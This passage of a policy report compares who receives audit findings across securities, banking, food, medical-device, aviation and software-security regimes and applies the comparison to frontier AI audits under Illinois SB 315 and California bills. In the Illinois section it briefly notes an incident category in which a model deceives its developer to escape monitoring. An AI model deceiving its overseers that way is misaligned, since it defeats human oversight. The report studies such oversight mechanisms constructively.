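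Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the rule. In two months of 2011, Francine recounts, more than 24 companies based mainly in China disclosed auditor resignations, accounting irregularities, or both. Some auditors' resignation letters mentioned possible illegal acts under section 10A, but outsiders could not find out whether those auditors had also reported to the SEC. Confidentiality probably helps companies and auditors speak openly, but publishing an annual count of such reports, with no names, would preserve it. An AI regulator could publish this count from the start.

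It would also need a way to track the reports. In 2003 the SEC's enforcement staff were building a computer system to do this. Eight years later, when Francine first asked for all the figures since 2003, the SEC replied that the request was too extensive because the system was still not in place.

The reports that did arrive were mostly serious. Of the 29 companies in the GAO's count, eight had faced SEC action by May 2003 and ten were under active investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, in some because the company was very small or had gone out of business, and in others because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. This is to be expected, since an auditor must reach three conclusions against the company before reporting. The threshold keeps trivial reports from reaching the regulator, but it also means the regulator learns of serious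 problems late.

American law also requires a warning that does not depend on the auditor's willingness to accuse anyone. When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must disclose it publicly and describe any recent disagreement over accounting or the scope of the audit. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in fiscal year 2002 and reviewed all of them, partly to look for cases in which an auditor should have reported under section 10A. A similar duty for AI developers would impose little burden and would give the regulator a reason to ask questions when a developer suddenly changes auditors, even if the old auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement.

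These duties only help if the auditor finds the problem. In April 2011 the SEC sanctioned Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network over their audits of Satyam, a company at the centre of a large fraud. It accused them of failing to carry out procedures that could reasonably be expected to detect illegal acts, which section 10A also requires, not of hiding what they knew. An auditor can avoid a duty to report problems by not looking very hard for them, so a rule about who receives an AI audit report also needs a minimum standard for the audit.

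### European Union rules: the route depends on the finding

The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 covers auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. As adopted in 2014, it requires auditors to report different findings from the same audit through different channels.

Under Article 7, an auditor who has reasonable grounds to suspect an irregularity, including fraud in the accounts, must tell the company and invite it to investigate, deal with the problem and prevent it from happening again. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authorities the member state has chosen for this purpose.

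Article 7 resembles section 10A, but the auditor has to act sooner, because a reasonable suspicion is enough and can concern something that has not happened yet. But a company can satisfy Article 7 more easily. An American auditor must judge whether the company has taken appropriate action, whereas Article 7, read literally, requires the auditor to inform the authorities only if the company does not investigate. A slow or half-hearted investigation might therefore keep the matter private. Article 7 also sets no deadline for the company to start investigating.

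Article 12 closes much of this gap for the most serious findings. It requires the auditor to report "promptly" to the company's supervisor any information that may bring about one of three things:

- a material breach of the rules that govern the company's licence or its business
- a material threat to the company's ability to keep operating, or doubt about it
- a refusal by the auditor to give an opinion on the accounts, or an adverse or qualified opinion.

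The auditor doesn't have to give the company a chance to respond first. An auditor who discovers that a bank may no longer meet the conditions of its licence should tell the supervisor at once, even if the bank promises to fix the problem within days. The duty to report also covers problems at closely linked companies that the same auditor examines. A member state may name the body that oversees auditors as the recipient instead of the company's own supervisor.

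This is close to the emergency exception discussed in the previous section, and the threshold is in writing. It would suit AI better than the American trigger in one important respect, because Section 10A starts with an illegal act, and a model that gives useful help with a cyberattack may not put its developer in breach of any law. A threat to the company's survival triggers Article 12 even without any wrongdoing. An AI law could use a similar test, based on how much harm a finding points to.

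The trigger based on the auditor's opinion has a weakness that section 10A shares. A company that persuades its auditor to give a clean opinion instead of a qualified one improves the published report and also removes a reason for the auditor to tell the supervisor. The other triggers in Article 12 still apply, but they too depend on the auditor's judgement.

A third kind of information stays inside the company unless an authority asks for it. Under Article 11, the auditor must give the audit committee an additional report no later than the main audit report. It reveals much more than the main report, including significant weaknesses in financial controls and whether management has fixed them, suspected breaches of the law, any serious difficulties during the audit, and whether the company handed over everything the auditor requested. If the authorities that oversee auditors request this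 report, the auditor must provide it without delay.

The usual weakness of on-request access is that a company can hide a report's existence. The EU rule avoids this because every audit of a public-interest entity produces an additional report, and the main report must confirm that the auditor's opinion is consistent with the additional one. The authority still has to guess which reports are worth reading.

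The regulation also requires a record similar to the log of provisional findings suggested earlier. Before the auditor issues either report, a second auditor who did not work on the audit must review the draft. The reviewer records the opinions in the draft and the evidence behind the main judgements, and assesses which errors in the accounts the company corrected and which it did not. The audit firm must keep these records for at least five years, so an investigator who suspects that a company talked its auditor out of a finding can compare them with the final text. This safeguard is imperfect because the company may have applied pressure before the draft existed.

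Articles 7 and 12 both protect an auditor who informs the authorities in good faith from any claim of breaching a contract or a legal duty of confidentiality. AI auditors would need the same protection because their contracts are confidential, and an auditor who finds something alarming might otherwise have to choose between breaching the contract and saying nothing.

Since July 2024, Irish law has also applied Article 7 to auditors who check companies' sustainability reports (Law Reform Commission, *Companies Act 2014*, 2014). An auditor who suspects an irregularity in such a report must first raise it with the company, then go to the authorities if the company does not investigate.

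### Germany: the full report goes to the supervisors

German banking law relies much less on the auditor to decide what is serious enough to report. As of April 2025, section 26 of the Banking Act (KWG) generally required a bank's auditor to send the full report on the annual accounts to BaFin, the financial regulator, and to the Bundesbank, the central bank, without delay after finishing the audit. The same duty applied to auditors of a banking group's accounts and to auditors who carried out an extra examination for a deposit-protection scheme.

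The auditor sends the report directly to two authorities, so the bank can't hold it back or replace it with a summary. The auditor must send it whether the findings are good or bad, and so doesn't accuse anyone by sending it. This may make the duty easier to carry out than the American one, under which an auditor who reports has in effect declared that the client's management and board have failed. It also means that an auditor who wants to protect the bank can't simply stay silent and would have to leave something out of a report that both authorities will receive.

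Section 26 does not regulate what happens before the audit ends. It sets no period for the bank to comment on a draft and does not require the auditor to keep earlier versions for the supervisors, so the two can still bargain over drafts.

The law also makes an exception that reduces how much supervisors have to read. When savings banks and cooperative banks are audited by their own associations, the auditor sends the report only if BaFin asks for it. Every bank must still submit its annual accounts with the auditor's opinion, or with a statement that the auditor refused to give one, so BaFin can use refusals to decide which reports to request. An AI regulator with few staff could similarly receive a one-page conclusion from every audit and the full report from the riskiest developers.

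Germany has since revised its banking law. The Institute of Public Auditors, the IDW (2025), objected to a draft amendment to section 26 that would have required the audit report to state when the bank formally adopted its accounts, a date auditors usually don't know when they finish the report. The dispute concerned the report's contents, not who receives it. The first article of the resulting act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bankenrichtlinienumsetzungs- und Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2026), does not change section 26, and two other articles make further amendments to the Banking Act.

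### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who hears first | When the regulator hears | Firm's chance to respond | Firm's power over the text | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 10A | Management and audit committee | One business day after the auditor reports to the board, or two if the company stays silent | Time to repair the problem, with no fixed limit | Company may write the notice; it can't change the auditor's own report | Confidential, like investigation files |
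| EU Article 7 | The company | If the company does not investigate; no fixed deadline | Invitation to investigate and fix the problem | None given | None required |
| EU Article 12 | Supervisor, though the auditor may also tell the company | Promptly | None required | None given | None required |
| EU Article 11, additional report | Audit committee | On request, then without delay | Discussion with the auditor | None given | Only to third parties that national law allows |
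| German section 26, general rule | Order between bank and supervisors not fixed | Without delay after the audit ends | None given | None given | None required |
| German section 26, savings and cooperative banks audited by their own associations | The bank | If BaFin asks | None given | None given | None required |

None of these rules lets the company veto or redact what the auditor sends to the regulator, and none sets a formal period for correcting facts. Accountants and managers argue over the figures throughout an audit, so they should catch most factual errors before the auditor writes the report. The American and EU rules that require the auditor to tell the company first give it time to investigate or fix a problem rather than to correct the report, and this can take much longer than checking a server log.

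### Where the comparison with AI is weak

These rules rely on standards that AI auditing lacks. An American auditor must decide whether an illegal act has a material effect on the accounts and whether it justifies a departure from the standard audit report. Both decisions require judgement, but accountants share a set of standards and a usual form of report. An AI auditor who finds that a filter failed in 8 of 100 trials has no agreed way to decide whether that is material, so a developer could dispute every decision to go to the regulator. A law that copied section 10A would have to define the threshold itself, perhaps by referring to the developer's published safety policy.

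Financial auditors also have more to lose than AI evaluators. Only registered accounting firms can audit companies under section 10A, and an American oversight board sets their standards and can discipline them. An auditor suspended from practising before the SEC can lose a large part of its business. AI evaluators have no licence to lose, which lowers F, the penalty for a hidden finding in Tirole's condition, and makes it riskier to let the auditor decide when the regulator should know.

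An AI auditor's threat to resign is also weaker than a financial auditor's. A listed company needs an auditor to meet its legal duties and must tell the public when one leaves. A developer that commissioned a voluntary audit can go without an auditor, and outsiders may not learn that the auditor has left unless its contract or the law requires an announcement. The threat is stronger where the law requires audits, provided there are enough qualified auditors for the regulator to be strict about who replaces the one that left.

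The SEC can also promise confidentiality that a new AI regulator might not be able to offer. Its rules exempt section 10A reports from freedom-of-information requests for as long as they exempt its investigation files, though the SEC can share the reports with other law enforcement agencies. A leaked AI audit report could also be more dangerous than a leaked financial one, because it may contain working methods for defeating a safeguard.

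## Disclosure rules in food, medical device, aviation and security audits

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act sets no deadline for a company to fix a problem before its auditor goes to the regulator, and investors may lose money in the meantime. Where people could be poisoned or injured because a report is late, regulators have usually set a deadline, and some let the examiner report to them without waiting for the firm.

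### Food: the regulator hears about dangers first

A 2011 American law lets accredited private bodies audit and certify foreign food firms. FDA's *Accreditation of Third-Party Auditors/Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2013), the agency's proposal for carrying out the law, aimed to stop harmful food before it reached American consumers and to reduce duplicate audits. FDA explained in a later amendment that the auditors must arrive unannounced.

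Section 1.656 of the food and drug regulations (FindLaw's reprint, as of January 2025) requires the auditor to send a report directly to FDA within 45 days of a "regulatory" audit, the kind that can lead to a certificate. The auditor must do this whether the findings are good or bad, and the section gives the audited firm no comment period and no power to redact.

An auditor who finds a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health must notify FDA immediately, because forty-five days would be far too long to wait when food is contaminated. The notice only has to identify the firm, the facility and the condition, so it can go out within hours. The auditor doesn't have to establish the cause, show that anyone has fallen ill or propose a fix.

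The auditor decides whether a condition is serious enough to report. The threshold is low, because any condition that could contribute to a serious risk qualifies. Under section 10A, by contrast, an auditor must reach three separate conclusions against the company before the SEC is notified.

The duty to warn FDA also covers "consultative" audits, which a firm commissions for its own use and whose reports the auditor does not have to submit. A firm can therefore use one to prepare for certification in private, unless the auditor finds something dangerous. This sensibly addresses the worry that firms will tell auditors less if the regulator sees everything, because the firm loses confidentiality only for the most serious findings.

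After notifying FDA, the auditor must immediately tell the firm, or may tell both at the same time "where feasible and reliable". This delays the firm's notice very little, but the firm cannot read the notice and argue against it before FDA receives it. In practice, the warehouse manager may well be present when an auditor finds rats, and section 1.656 does not forbid them to discuss the finding.

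According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, the auditor must verify that a firm has carried out its repair plan before certifying the firm. The auditor can use any reliable method for an ordinary deficiency, but if it has reported a danger to FDA, someone must check the repair on site, which makes it harder to fake. If the auditor later suspends or withdraws a certificate, it must tell FDA immediately and give the reason.

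### Medical devices: five working days for the worst findings

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same yearly audit of a manufacturer. The manufacturer chooses the auditor from an approved list and pays for the audit, as MDSAP's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains, and the regulators are not party to the contract. Canada requires the resulting certificate for most classes of device, while the FDA accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspections. NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026) describes a revision of the auditors' instructions in February 2026.

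These auditors have the same reason to please their clients as AI auditors do. The programme limits the damage by making them score each failing, which it calls a nonconformity, with a formula. MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) sets it out, and in symbols it is

grade = min(5, b + r + d + s)

Here b is 3 if the failing directly affects how the firm designs or makes its devices, and 1 if the effect is indirect. The auditor adds one point (r) if a recent audit found the same kind of failing, another (d) if the firm neither documented a required procedure nor carried it out properly, and another (s) if the failing led the firm to release faulty devices.

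For example, if a manufacturer that sterilises devices with radiation skips the quarterly dose checks that its chosen standard requires, the failing starts at 3 because the checks assure sterility. It rises to 5 if the auditor found the same failing a year earlier and faulty devices have since gone on sale. If a manufacturer skips an annual test that only its own handbook requires, and nothing in the process has changed, the failing starts at 1 and could reach at most 4 with all three extra points.

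The auditor may not lower a grade because the manufacturer has fixed the problem. A grade can change only through the auditor's documented appeals process, where the manufacturer can argue that the auditor made a mistake. This separates fixing a problem from controlling what is reported about it better than section 10A does. Under section 10A, the SEC gets no report if the company fixes the problem in time.

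In a Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) audit, the manufacturer learns the findings first. According to Lewandowski-Walker's FDA training slides, *Overview Of The MDSAP Audit Process*, auditors review the findings with the firm during the audit and issue them formally on the last day. The manufacturer then has 15 calendar days to submit a repair plan and 30 days after the audit to show that it is carrying the plan out, according to the certification company SAI Assurance. The programme's guidance gives firms one month to respond fully to findings of grade 4 or 5. After an ordinary FDA inspection, they would get 15 working days.

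For the worst findings, the regulators do not wait for that response. MDSAP's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) gives the auditor five working days to warn all of them if the audit produces any of the following:

- one or more findings of grade 5
- more than two findings of grade 4
- a perceived threat to public health
- fraud or a counterfeit product.

If the audit triggers a warning, the auditor must then send regulators the complete file within 45 days of the end of the audit. If it triggers no warning, the auditor has 90 days. The file contains the final report, the findings, the manufacturer's repair plan and the auditor's assessment of that plan, so regulators can read the findings and the manufacturer's response together. Each regulator then decides for itself whether to act.

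The formula decides much of this, but the auditor still has some discretion. The guidelines tell auditors to combine several instances of one failing into a single finding, so an auditor who wanted to protect a client could try to merge three grade 4 findings into two. The regulators would then wait up to 90 days instead of five working days, but they would still get the file. To hide the problem completely, the auditor would have to leave out the evidence.

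Another weakness is that the formula measures a failing's history and consequences better than its potential for harm. If the auditor catches a new and very dangerous failing before any device goes on sale, it scores 3, or 4 if the firm also had no written procedure. Neither score is high enough by itself to trigger a warning, so the auditor would have to invoke the separate trigger for a threat to public health, which depends on judgement.

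The regulators also assess each auditing organisation every year and sit in on some of its audits, which makes them more likely to notice an omission. Under a separate rule in the eCFR, American manufacturers must report an incident to FDA within five working days of learning that it requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A manufacturer that persuaded its auditor not to disclose such an incident would still be breaking the law if it failed to report it.

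### Air accidents: rejected comments go into the report

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The investigators work for a state authority, not an airline, and that authority must be independent of the aviation regulator. They investigate one event rather than conduct an audit, but Annex 13 has unusually detailed rules about who may comment on a draft report and what happens to the comments.

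States now have 30 days to comment, which they can extend to 60 on request, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association IATA and the pilots' federation IFALPA. The 13th edition of Annex 13, from July 2024, shortened the period from the 60 days in earlier editions. Many descriptions of the rules still give 60 days, and some national procedures, such as those of Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, still use it.

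The draft report goes to several states at once, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based. According to ICAO training slides, the airline and the manufacturer receive it through their own states. The investigators ask for "significant and substantiated" comments and change the draft if they agree with one. Otherwise, the state that made the comment can have it appended to the published report.

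ICAO's *Processing comments on the draft final report*, another set of slides, quotes the earlier edition's limit on this right. States may append only specific technical points on which they and the investigators could not agree, not editorial ones. A manufacturer's state could attach an argument that the investigators misread engine data, but not a complaint that the report sounds harsh. Under the same edition, a state can't delay the report by staying silent, because the investigators go ahead once the comment period ends unless the states have agreed to extend it.

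The slides also give a model procedure for a fictional country. The lead investigator has ten business days to assess the comments and record the result on a form, then ten more to revise the draft. ICAO's reviewers look for evidence that states follow such a procedure. A similar form for AI audits would help a regulator tell whether "8 of 100" became "5 of 97" because the developer produced a server log or because its lawyer kept pressing for the change.

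An air accident investigation also has several commenters with opposing interests. The airline would prefer that investigators blame the aircraft, while the manufacturer would prefer that they blame the crew. If one side wins an improper change to the draft, the other has a reason to object. A developer commenting on an AI audit usually has no opponent, so the same check would require someone else, most plausibly the regulator, to see the draft.

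Investigators can recommend urgent preventive action at any stage before the final report if they decide the danger justifies it. The state that receives a recommendation must say within 90 days what it will do, or why it will do nothing, according to a text that ICAO discussed at a 2008 meeting. Investigators should also publish a preliminary report of the established facts within 30 days of an accident that attracts great public attention.

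The final report on an aviation accident should be public within 12 months if possible. If the report is late, the investigating state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. If that state publishes neither promptly, another participating state can ask it for permission to release the safety issues itself, and 30 days of silence counts as consent. An AI law could similarly let an auditor ask the developer for permission to warn other companies about a flaw, and treat silence as consent.

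These deadlines are hard to enforce against governments. In IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports*, seven aviation bodies complained that states comply inconsistently and that some never finish their reports. According to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*, ICAO has since adopted an amendment giving investigators immediate and unrestricted access to evidence, but it doesn't take effect until November 2028.

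### Software flaws: the vendor first, until time runs out

Security researchers have developed a different way to deal with firms that won't act, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and names a date for publication. The vendor can use the time to write and distribute a fix, but the researcher publishes on that date whether or not the fix is ready.

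The period is often 90 days, largely because Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted it in 2014. Under the team's 2021 policy, if a vendor fixed a flaw in time, Project Zero waited about another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users could install the fix. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organization that coordinates such reports, has traditionally allowed 45 days. These periods are conventions without legal force, and the finder or the coordinator decides when a case is urgent.

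The deadline works because the researcher usually doesn't need the vendor's permission to publish. An AI auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can't threaten to publish unless the contract or the law allows it. Publication is also riskier for some AI flaws. A vendor can often repair a faulty line of code completely, whereas a developer that trains its model to resist one way around a filter may leave similar ways open. Publishing the working prompts after 90 days could then help attackers more than users. It would be safer if, at the deadline, the auditor sent the details to the regulator and the public got only a description that attackers can't use.

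### What goes with a larger public role

Industries also differ in how much auditing they leave to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It rated each industry low, medium or high on features such as the uncertainty of its risks, the possible harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying a firm's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these ratings were high and a few firms dominated the market.

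The individual ratings suggest that some of these features matter more than others. Harm and the cost of checking fit the pattern fairly well, since nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical software, where public bodies are heavily involved, all rate medium or high on both. Sensitivity fits less well. Information about radio devices rates high because of export controls, yet private bodies collect and judge the evidence. Medical software rates low, but the FDA is directly involved. Uncertainty is hard to assess because none of the nine industries rates high on it, though the researchers think advanced AI probably does.

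The ratings, converted into numbers from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and averaged over all the features, range from 1.43 for accounting and radio devices to 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. The researchers gave AI a range, from 1.7 to 2.86, because they were so unsure about it. Even the bottom of that range is above the averages for accounting, radio devices and securities ratings. If the comparison is sound, it counts against copying section 10A, which comes from one of the industries that least resemble AI.

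Nine cases can't show what causes what, and some of the measures are crude. The researchers measured uncertainty partly by the length of an industry's technical standards, and public concern by counting news search results. They did not test whether a larger public role made audits work better, or examine what happens to the results after an audit.

Stein and colleagues compare public bodies' access to information across industries. In nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices, the public body can obtain information on demand. For power grids and company accounts, it can do so if it suspects a problem, and for radio devices and securities ratings its access is limited. On-request access therefore seems to work best where the regulator has enough staff and authority to ask often. Stein and colleagues estimate that overseeing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US could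 take hundreds of public employees.

### Whether dangerous findings bypass the firm

The four regimes in this section only loosely fit a pattern in which routine findings go through the firm and dangerous ones go straight to the regulator. The Swiss rule for financial firms, which varies the route with the seriousness of the problem, comes close to that pattern, as does Article 12 of the EU's audit regulation.

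| Regime | Ordinary findings | What speeds up disclosure | Who decides | Who hears first when it is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food certification | Report to FDA within 45 days | A condition that could contribute to a serious public health risk | Auditor | FDA, or FDA and the firm together |
| MDSAP | Firm on the last day; regulators within 90 days | Grade 5, three findings of grade 4, a health threat, fraud or counterfeits | Scoring formula and auditor | Firm, for graded findings; otherwise no fixed order |
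| ICAO Annex 13 | Draft to several states, then a public report | A need for prompt preventive action | Investigating authority | Authorities able to act |
| Coordinated software disclosure | Vendor, then the public, often after 90 days | Attackers already using the flaw | Finder or coordinator | Vendor, with much less time |

Only the food rule clearly puts the regulator ahead of the firm. Even there, routine reports also go directly to FDA, so danger affects how quickly a report reaches FDA more than the route it takes. Under MDSAP, the manufacturer knows about a grade 5 finding before any regulator. Software researchers normally tell no regulator. Section 10A differs most clearly from the food rule, because the auditor reports even a serious illegal act to the company first.

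In all four fields, a firm has less time to act before others hear of a problem when the problem is dangerous, and the firm never decides whether a finding is dangerous enough to shorten that time. A developer that writes its own contract with an auditor can easily end up without this second safeguard. For example, a clause that lets the auditor warn the regulator "if both parties agree that the risk is serious" would give the developer a veto over the warning.

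### The closest match for AI

MDSAP most closely resembles a frontier AI audit. The manufacturer hires and pays a private auditor, the product is technically complex, and the audit covers the firm's practices as well as the product. Several governments can also use the same report, which would suit developers that release the same model in many countries. The food rule is a better guide to handling emergencies, and Annex 13 is a better guide to handling disagreements.

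The invented filter from earlier sections shows how a version of MDSAP might work. An auditor finds that the filter fails in 8 of 100 trials, and the failure starts at grade 3 because it directly affects safety. If last year's audit found the same weakness and the developer has since released the model, the grade rises to 5, and the regulator gets a warning within five working days. In that time the developer, which has known the result since the last day of the audit, can produce the server logs that void three of the trials. Five working days is slightly longer than the three-day comment period that worked best in the illustrative figures.

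If the model is unreleased and the weakness is new, the same failure stays at grade 3 and the regulator might not hear about it for 90 days. By then the developer could have released the model. An AI scheme would need a much shorter deadline for ordinary reports, perhaps tied to the release date, and a separate trigger for severe danger like the one in the food rule. It would also have to count from when the auditor discovers the danger. The MDSAP policy counts from the end of the audit, which adds little delay when an audit lasts a few days but could add a lot if an AI audit lasts months.

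The formula is the hardest part to copy because it relies on a detailed international standard, ISO 13485, whose clauses determine whether a failing starts at 1 or 3. AI auditors have no equivalent, so they would have to assign the grades themselves until one exists. Stein and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by having public bodies run the most sensitive model tests and leaving governance audits, most security audits and simpler tests to private firms. The regulator would then already know the most dangerous results, so the order of disclosure would matter only for the rest.

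## Laws and proposals on who receives frontier AI audit reports

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Under its law, SB 315, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which may redact it before the state or the public reads it. An earlier draft of SB 315, and bills in California and New York, would have let officials read more. The question of who receives the report first largely doesn't arise under European Union law, because the regulator runs the examination itself.

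### The path of an Illinois audit report

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously, and OpenAI had endorsed it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The law requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

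The auditor has a fairly narrow task under the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer writes the framework. Suppose the invented developer from earlier sections has promised that its filter will stop 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. If the filter failed to stop 8 of 100 attempts in a test, that would be a deviation, and the auditor would have to describe it if it was material. If the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same result might not appear in the report.

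Once the auditor has finished, the report takes this path:

1. The developer receives the signed report.
2. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.
3. If either office asks, the developer must give it access to the report, again with redactions.
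4. The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

Law firms have given their clients conflicting accounts of what the state receives. Crowell & Moring says in an alert that the developer publishes only a summary and gives the state the report on request. Cooley says the developer publishes the summary and the redacted report but gives officials "the audit report", which a client could take to mean the full text. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) say the developer sends the redacted report to the two state offices within 30 days, without any request. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), also says officials receive a redacted copy, and adds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one.

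The statute supports the last three firms' reading. One clause requires the developer to publish the redacted report and send it to the state, and a separate clause lets the state ask for access. Crowell & Moring's account leaves out the first of these duties. A developer that relied on that account could miss the deadline and face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

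The developer redacts the report itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. In the invented case, the developer could easily justify blacking out the prompts that defeated the filter, but would find it harder to justify blacking out the number 8. The Act doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check the redactions, and the auditor has no duty to say whether they hide an important finding.

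The 30 days begin when the developer receives the signed report, so the wait does nothing to correct the auditor's mistakes. Using the earlier illustrative figures, in which 90 per cent of findings are true and each day's delay on a true finding costs $50,000, a 30-day wait would cost an average of $1.35 million per finding. Faster delivery would help Illinois less than that figure suggests, because the Act provides for fines but gives the state no power to block a model's release.

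A bigger gap is that the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and does not mention drafts. A developer could spend months arguing over a draft before the 30-day deadline for telling the state begins to run. Starting the 30 days when the auditor finishes gathering evidence would remove the incentive to prolong the argument.

### How the state lost access to the full report

The bill's history explains the seemingly odd provision that lets officials ask for a redacted report after they have already received one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, also required the developer to send the state a redacted copy. But if officials asked for more, the developer could redact "only to the extent required by federal law", so trade secrets and working attack methods would mostly have stayed in.

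Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) eight days later. It kept officials' right to request a copy but let the developer make its usual redactions, and this wording became law. The right may still be useful because a requested copy may contain only redactions on the listed grounds, while the published copy may contain "appropriate" redactions, a word the Act does not define. Officials who suspect that a developer removed something merely embarrassing could therefore demand a less redacted copy, but they would still have to rely on the developer's judgment of what counts as a trade secret.

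The second amendment weakened the audit in other ways. It moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028. It replaced a duty to report "any identified instances of noncompliance" with a duty to describe material deviations, so the developer and the auditor can now dispute whether a deviation is material. It also let the developer restrict the auditor's note-taking, copying and removal of documents. An auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to maintain the dated log of provisional findings that would help a regulator detect whether a finding had been suppressed.

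The same amendment reduced how much of the auditor's writing the Illinois regulator can read, but it made the auditor more independent. It barred auditors from owning a stake in the developer and stopped the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result, neither of which the first version did. It also added the 30-day deadline and required the auditor to disclose its methods and conflicts of interest.

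### Whether the auditor can go to the state

The Illinois legislation neither requires nor expressly permits an auditor to warn the state about a danger, however serious. The developer may also impose "confidentiality requirements" on the auditor to protect the developer's secrets or public safety. An auditor who discovers a serious danger would have to tell the developer and wait, or warn the state and risk a lawsuit for breach of contract.

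The Act's whistleblower rules probably don't apply to an auditor's staff. They protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition doesn't specify the employer, so an auditor's staff might try to rely on it. But the developer must tell covered employees about these rights, for example through a workplace notice or a yearly written notice, and a large developer must run an anonymous complaints process for them. This suggests legislators meant the developer's own staff. The Act leaves Illinois's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else.

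The emergency reporting rules leave out most audit findings too. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. A filter that fails in a test has harmed nobody, so the finding would go through the ordinary route. But an audit could plausibly uncover one kind of incident before anyone is hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. If an auditor found evidence of this in the server logs and told the developer, the developer, rather than the auditor, would then have 72 hours to report it to the state.

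Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, and an auditor might use that channel. The Act does not say that such a report overrides a confidentiality agreement.

A draft of California's SB 53, as amended on 8 July 2025, would have barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that help them assess catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Outside assessors and their employees could have gone to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was creating a catastrophic risk or breaking the bill's transparency rules. Developers would also have had to publish any limits they had placed on what outside assessors could tell the public or the government, so readers of a bland assessment would have known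 whether the assessor was free to write a harsher one.

Under another California bill, the Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an auditor enrolled with the state would give its report to the company it had audited. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, the bill would have barred auditors from stopping their own employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. That would protect a junior auditor whose boss has buried a finding. It would do less for an audit firm that wants to disclose a finding but has promised the developer that it won't, although the bill's confidentiality rule exempts disclosures that state or federal law specifically permits.

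### Whether the developer can reply

Illinois gives the developer no formal right to see a draft, correct a fact or attach a reply. The developer will probably get a chance to do all three anyway, since it chooses the auditor and signs the contract. The auditor must also explain any material deviation from the developer's framework and "its rationale", so the report should include the developer's reasons, though in the auditor's words.

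The developer can publish a reply on its own website, next to the report. It also publishes a summary, which many readers will read instead of the report, and the Act does not require the auditor to write or approve the summary. In the summary of the invented audit, the developer might truthfully write that the filter "stopped the great majority of attacks". The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so flattering wording would usually be allowed.

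Leaving the developer's comments to a private contract serves readers badly, because it neither limits the developer's influence nor ensures that errors are corrected. A formal procedure could set a short deadline and require the auditor to record what changed. Without one, the developer may comment for as long as the auditor allows, and the state has no record of the exchange. The developer also has no guaranteed chance to comment, so a company that falls out with its auditor could receive a signed report with an obvious factual error and have 30 days to publish it.

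### What auditors and developers stand to lose

The penalties in SB 315 apply to developers, and the Act has no penalty for an auditor who omits or misstates a finding. Such an auditor would mainly risk a damaged reputation and a claim under ordinary law. The Act therefore adds almost nothing to F, the auditor's expected loss from being caught, in the collusion condition from the theory section. The Act's ban on fees that depend on the result does not reduce the auditor's wish to be rehired.

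A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer the audit duty covers. That is probably enough to make a developer file a report on time, but it is unlikely to matter much to one deciding whether to redact a finding that could delay a major release.

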